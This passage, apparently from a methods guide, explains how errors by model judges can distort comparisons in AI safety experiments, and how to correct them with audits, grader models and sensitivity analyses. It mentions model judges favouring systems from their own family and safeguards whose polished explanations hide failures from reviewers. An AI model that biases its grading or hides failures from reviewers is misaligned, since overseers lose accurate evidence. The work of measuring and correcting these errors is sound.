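J is 0.23 for the enrolled patients and 0.24 for the others, so comparing J would reveal almost no problem. But if 20% of enrolled patients truly had high needs, the cost records would flag about 69% of all enrolled patients, and correcting that figure with the error rates for the whole population would give an impossible 126%.

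The same thing happened, to a lesser degree, when Fiedler used engineering questions. The gap in J for Mistral Large was small enough to be due to chance, but the judge accepted 36% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and only 20% of Qwen's. The shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points when its true lead was 1.2 points. Engineers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

### Modelling graders and systems together

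When several people and models grade the same outputs, a statistical model can estimate their biases and the difference between the systems at the same time. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed a framework for this at the UK AI Security Institute. In simplified form, it treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + grader's leniency + system's quality + grader–system interaction

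A judge that is equally strict towards both systems has a low leniency term, which cancels out of the comparison. Any extra generosity or harshness towards one system is captured by the interaction term and remains in the comparison. By separating the two terms, engineers can see whether a judge that disagrees with people is merely strict or is unfair to one system.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated scores from a person and two model judges. Each model judge favours the system from its own model family. The estimated interactions point to this favouritism, but Dubois and colleagues say more data would be needed to confirm it because some of the intervals overlap. The framework can also treat graders as members of two groups, people and models, and use information from the whole group when one person has graded only a few outputs.

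An interaction shows that graders disagree about the systems but not which grader is right, so the engineers still have to decide whose labels to treat as the reference. An interaction can also arise when error rates are equal across arms. If true failure rates are 20% and 10%, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both arms will record 24% and 17%. An accurate reader would record a difference of 10 points rather than 7, and this discrepancy may appear in the model as an interaction.

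### Numerical scores

Some experiments record a score, such as the severity of harm, instead of a yes-or-no failure. Prediction-powered inference works the same way for scores, by adding the average gap between careful and automatic scores in each arm to that arm's automatic average. As an alternative, Nab describes fitting a line relating measured to true values in each arm, then using it to estimate the true average from the measured one. In the simulated iron trial, where the blood test read 5% too high in the supplement arm only, this means dividing that arm's average by 1.05 and leaving the other unchanged. Fitting the lines requires data from both arms, for example from a small pilot that assigns both treatments, because a line fitted only to untreated patients would not reveal the error in the supplement arm.

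### When there is no audit sample

Without careful labels, the engineers cannot correct the result, but they can work out how much the errors would have to differ between the arms to explain it. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, proved that if the treatment has no effect, either the ratio of the two arms' sensitivities or the ratio of their false-positive rates must be at least as far from 1 as the recorded risk ratio.

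In case A, the recorded ratio is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. If the safeguard is worthless, either sensitivity or the false-positive rate in the treatment arm must be no more than two-thirds of its value in the control arm. The actual sensitivities, 60% in the treatment arm and 90% in the control arm, differ by exactly that factor. Reading the 150 recorded failures would show that none was a false alarm, leaving only the difference in sensitivity to consider.

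The engineers then have to decide whether such a gap is plausible. If a judge found 88% of planted failures in one arm and 85% in the other, a fall from 90% to 60% on real failures would be surprising, though subtler failures could still produce it. If the safeguard had cut recorded failures from 90 to 9, sensitivity would have to fall from 90% to 9% to explain the whole drop, which would be hard to believe unless the safeguard was destroying the evidence.

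VanderWeele and Li recommend repeating the calculation for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. With 1,000 runs per arm, the interval in case A runs from 0.49 to 0.91. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 82% would be enough to make the interval include 1, so the result is much more fragile than it appears from the point estimate of 0.67.

They also compare measurement error with confounding. To explain away a risk ratio of 1.1, a confounder would have to be fairly strongly related to both treatment and outcome, with a risk ratio of about 1.43 for each. A 10% difference in sensitivity between arms could explain it away on its own, and random assignment doesn't rule out that difference as it does the confounder.

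*RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed language models, uses a similar analysis. Because a model judge identified the refusals, an appendix calculates how much mislabelling related to the outcome would reverse each result. The paper also repeats its main analysis with another judge, WildGuard, and finds the same overall pattern. The two judges could agree because they share a bias, but the calculation does not depend on their biases being different.

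### Errors that remain after correction

All corrections based on an audit treat its labels as the truth. The guarantee of prediction-powered inference covers any errors by the judge, but not errors by the careful reader. Suppose that in case A the safeguard's polished explanations also mislead the reader, who finds 18 of the 20 failures in the control audit but only 14 of the 20 in the treatment audit. Both methods would then estimate failure rates of 9% and 7%, and the safeguard would still seem to prevent more than a fifth of failures even though it prevents none.

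Even accurate labels may rest on a questionable definition of failure. Li found that one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that did not affect the benchmark's reward. Correcting the judge would bring its result into line with the reward, but that is an improvement only if the habit should not count as a failure.

A correction also cannot recover failures that left no trace. In the first invented experiment, the log showed all 100 failures with the safeguard but only 90 of the 100 without it. Even a perfect audit of the logs would estimate failure rates of 10% and 9%, so the safeguard would appear to increase failures by a ninth although it had no effect. If whole runs are missing, the engineers can at least calculate how much those runs could change the result. Here every run has a log, and only outside evidence,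 such as saved copies of the protected files, could reveal the other ten failures.
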